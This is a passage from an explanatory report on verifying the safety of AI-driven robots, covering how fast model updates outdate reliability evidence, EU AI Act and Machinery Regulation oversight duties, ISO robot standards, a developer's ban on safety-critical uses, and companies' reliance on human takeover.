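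Model updates can make reliability evidence outdated soon after it is collected. Google released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on 14 April 2026 and, according to Utomo, scheduled its shutdown for 31 August, 139 days later. A fleet of 1,000 robots running continuously would need 125 of those days to complete three million hours, so a developer would have the evidence at most two weeks before the shutdown. The hours would not count in full for the model's successor. Wan and colleagues add that retraining a planner against a check changes which plans reach the check, so even an unchanged module needs recalibration.

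### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, though it does not forbid them from operating autonomously. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A robot that refers its hardest cases to a person would have trouble meeting the oversight requirement if nobody were there to handle them.

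The duty is not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Whether the duty applies to a particular robot depends on how the law classifies the robot.

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess any machine whose safety function relies on machine learning that can change its own behaviour. The machine must also record data on its safety decisions and keep them for a year. These records would help investigators after an accident, but they would not show that an approved plan had been dangerous. If an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisory function, a person must be able to monitor and stop the machine remotely, and it must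 not run while that function is off.

The technical standard ISO 10218-1 covers industrial robots, ISO/TS 15066 gives guidance on limiting the force and power of robots that work beside people, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. ER 2 can stop a robot when someone comes too close, which Parada describes as a key requirement in standards for robots that work beside people. To comply, the manufacturer also has to show that this function is reliable enough.

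Research has paid limited attention to whether these checks are reliable enough to run unattended. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that the use of key safety standards lagged behind the technology. *ARC* (2026), which proposes a system for certifying robots, argues that the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests a model's behaviour but does not certify the whole robot or determine what it may do at a particular site.

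For now, the developer's own terms may be the tightest restriction. Google DeepMind bans safety-critical uses of ER 2, which include healthcare, transportation and any other area where safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The ban almost certainly covers caring for a resident who has fallen. It is less clear whether it covers work in a home kitchen, where a malfunction with a knife or a stove could injure someone but people may disagree about whether safety procedures are vital.

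Companies that sell or test robots still keep people available to take over. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* surveys homes, factories, warehouses, hospitals and other settings, and finds that wherever a company discloses what happens when its robot cannot cope, a person steps in. The manufacturer of the NEO home robot, for example, sells it with remote supervision for chores it can't yet do alone. The survey recommends that companies report how often people intervene per task or per shift, which the companies in its factory examples do not disclose.
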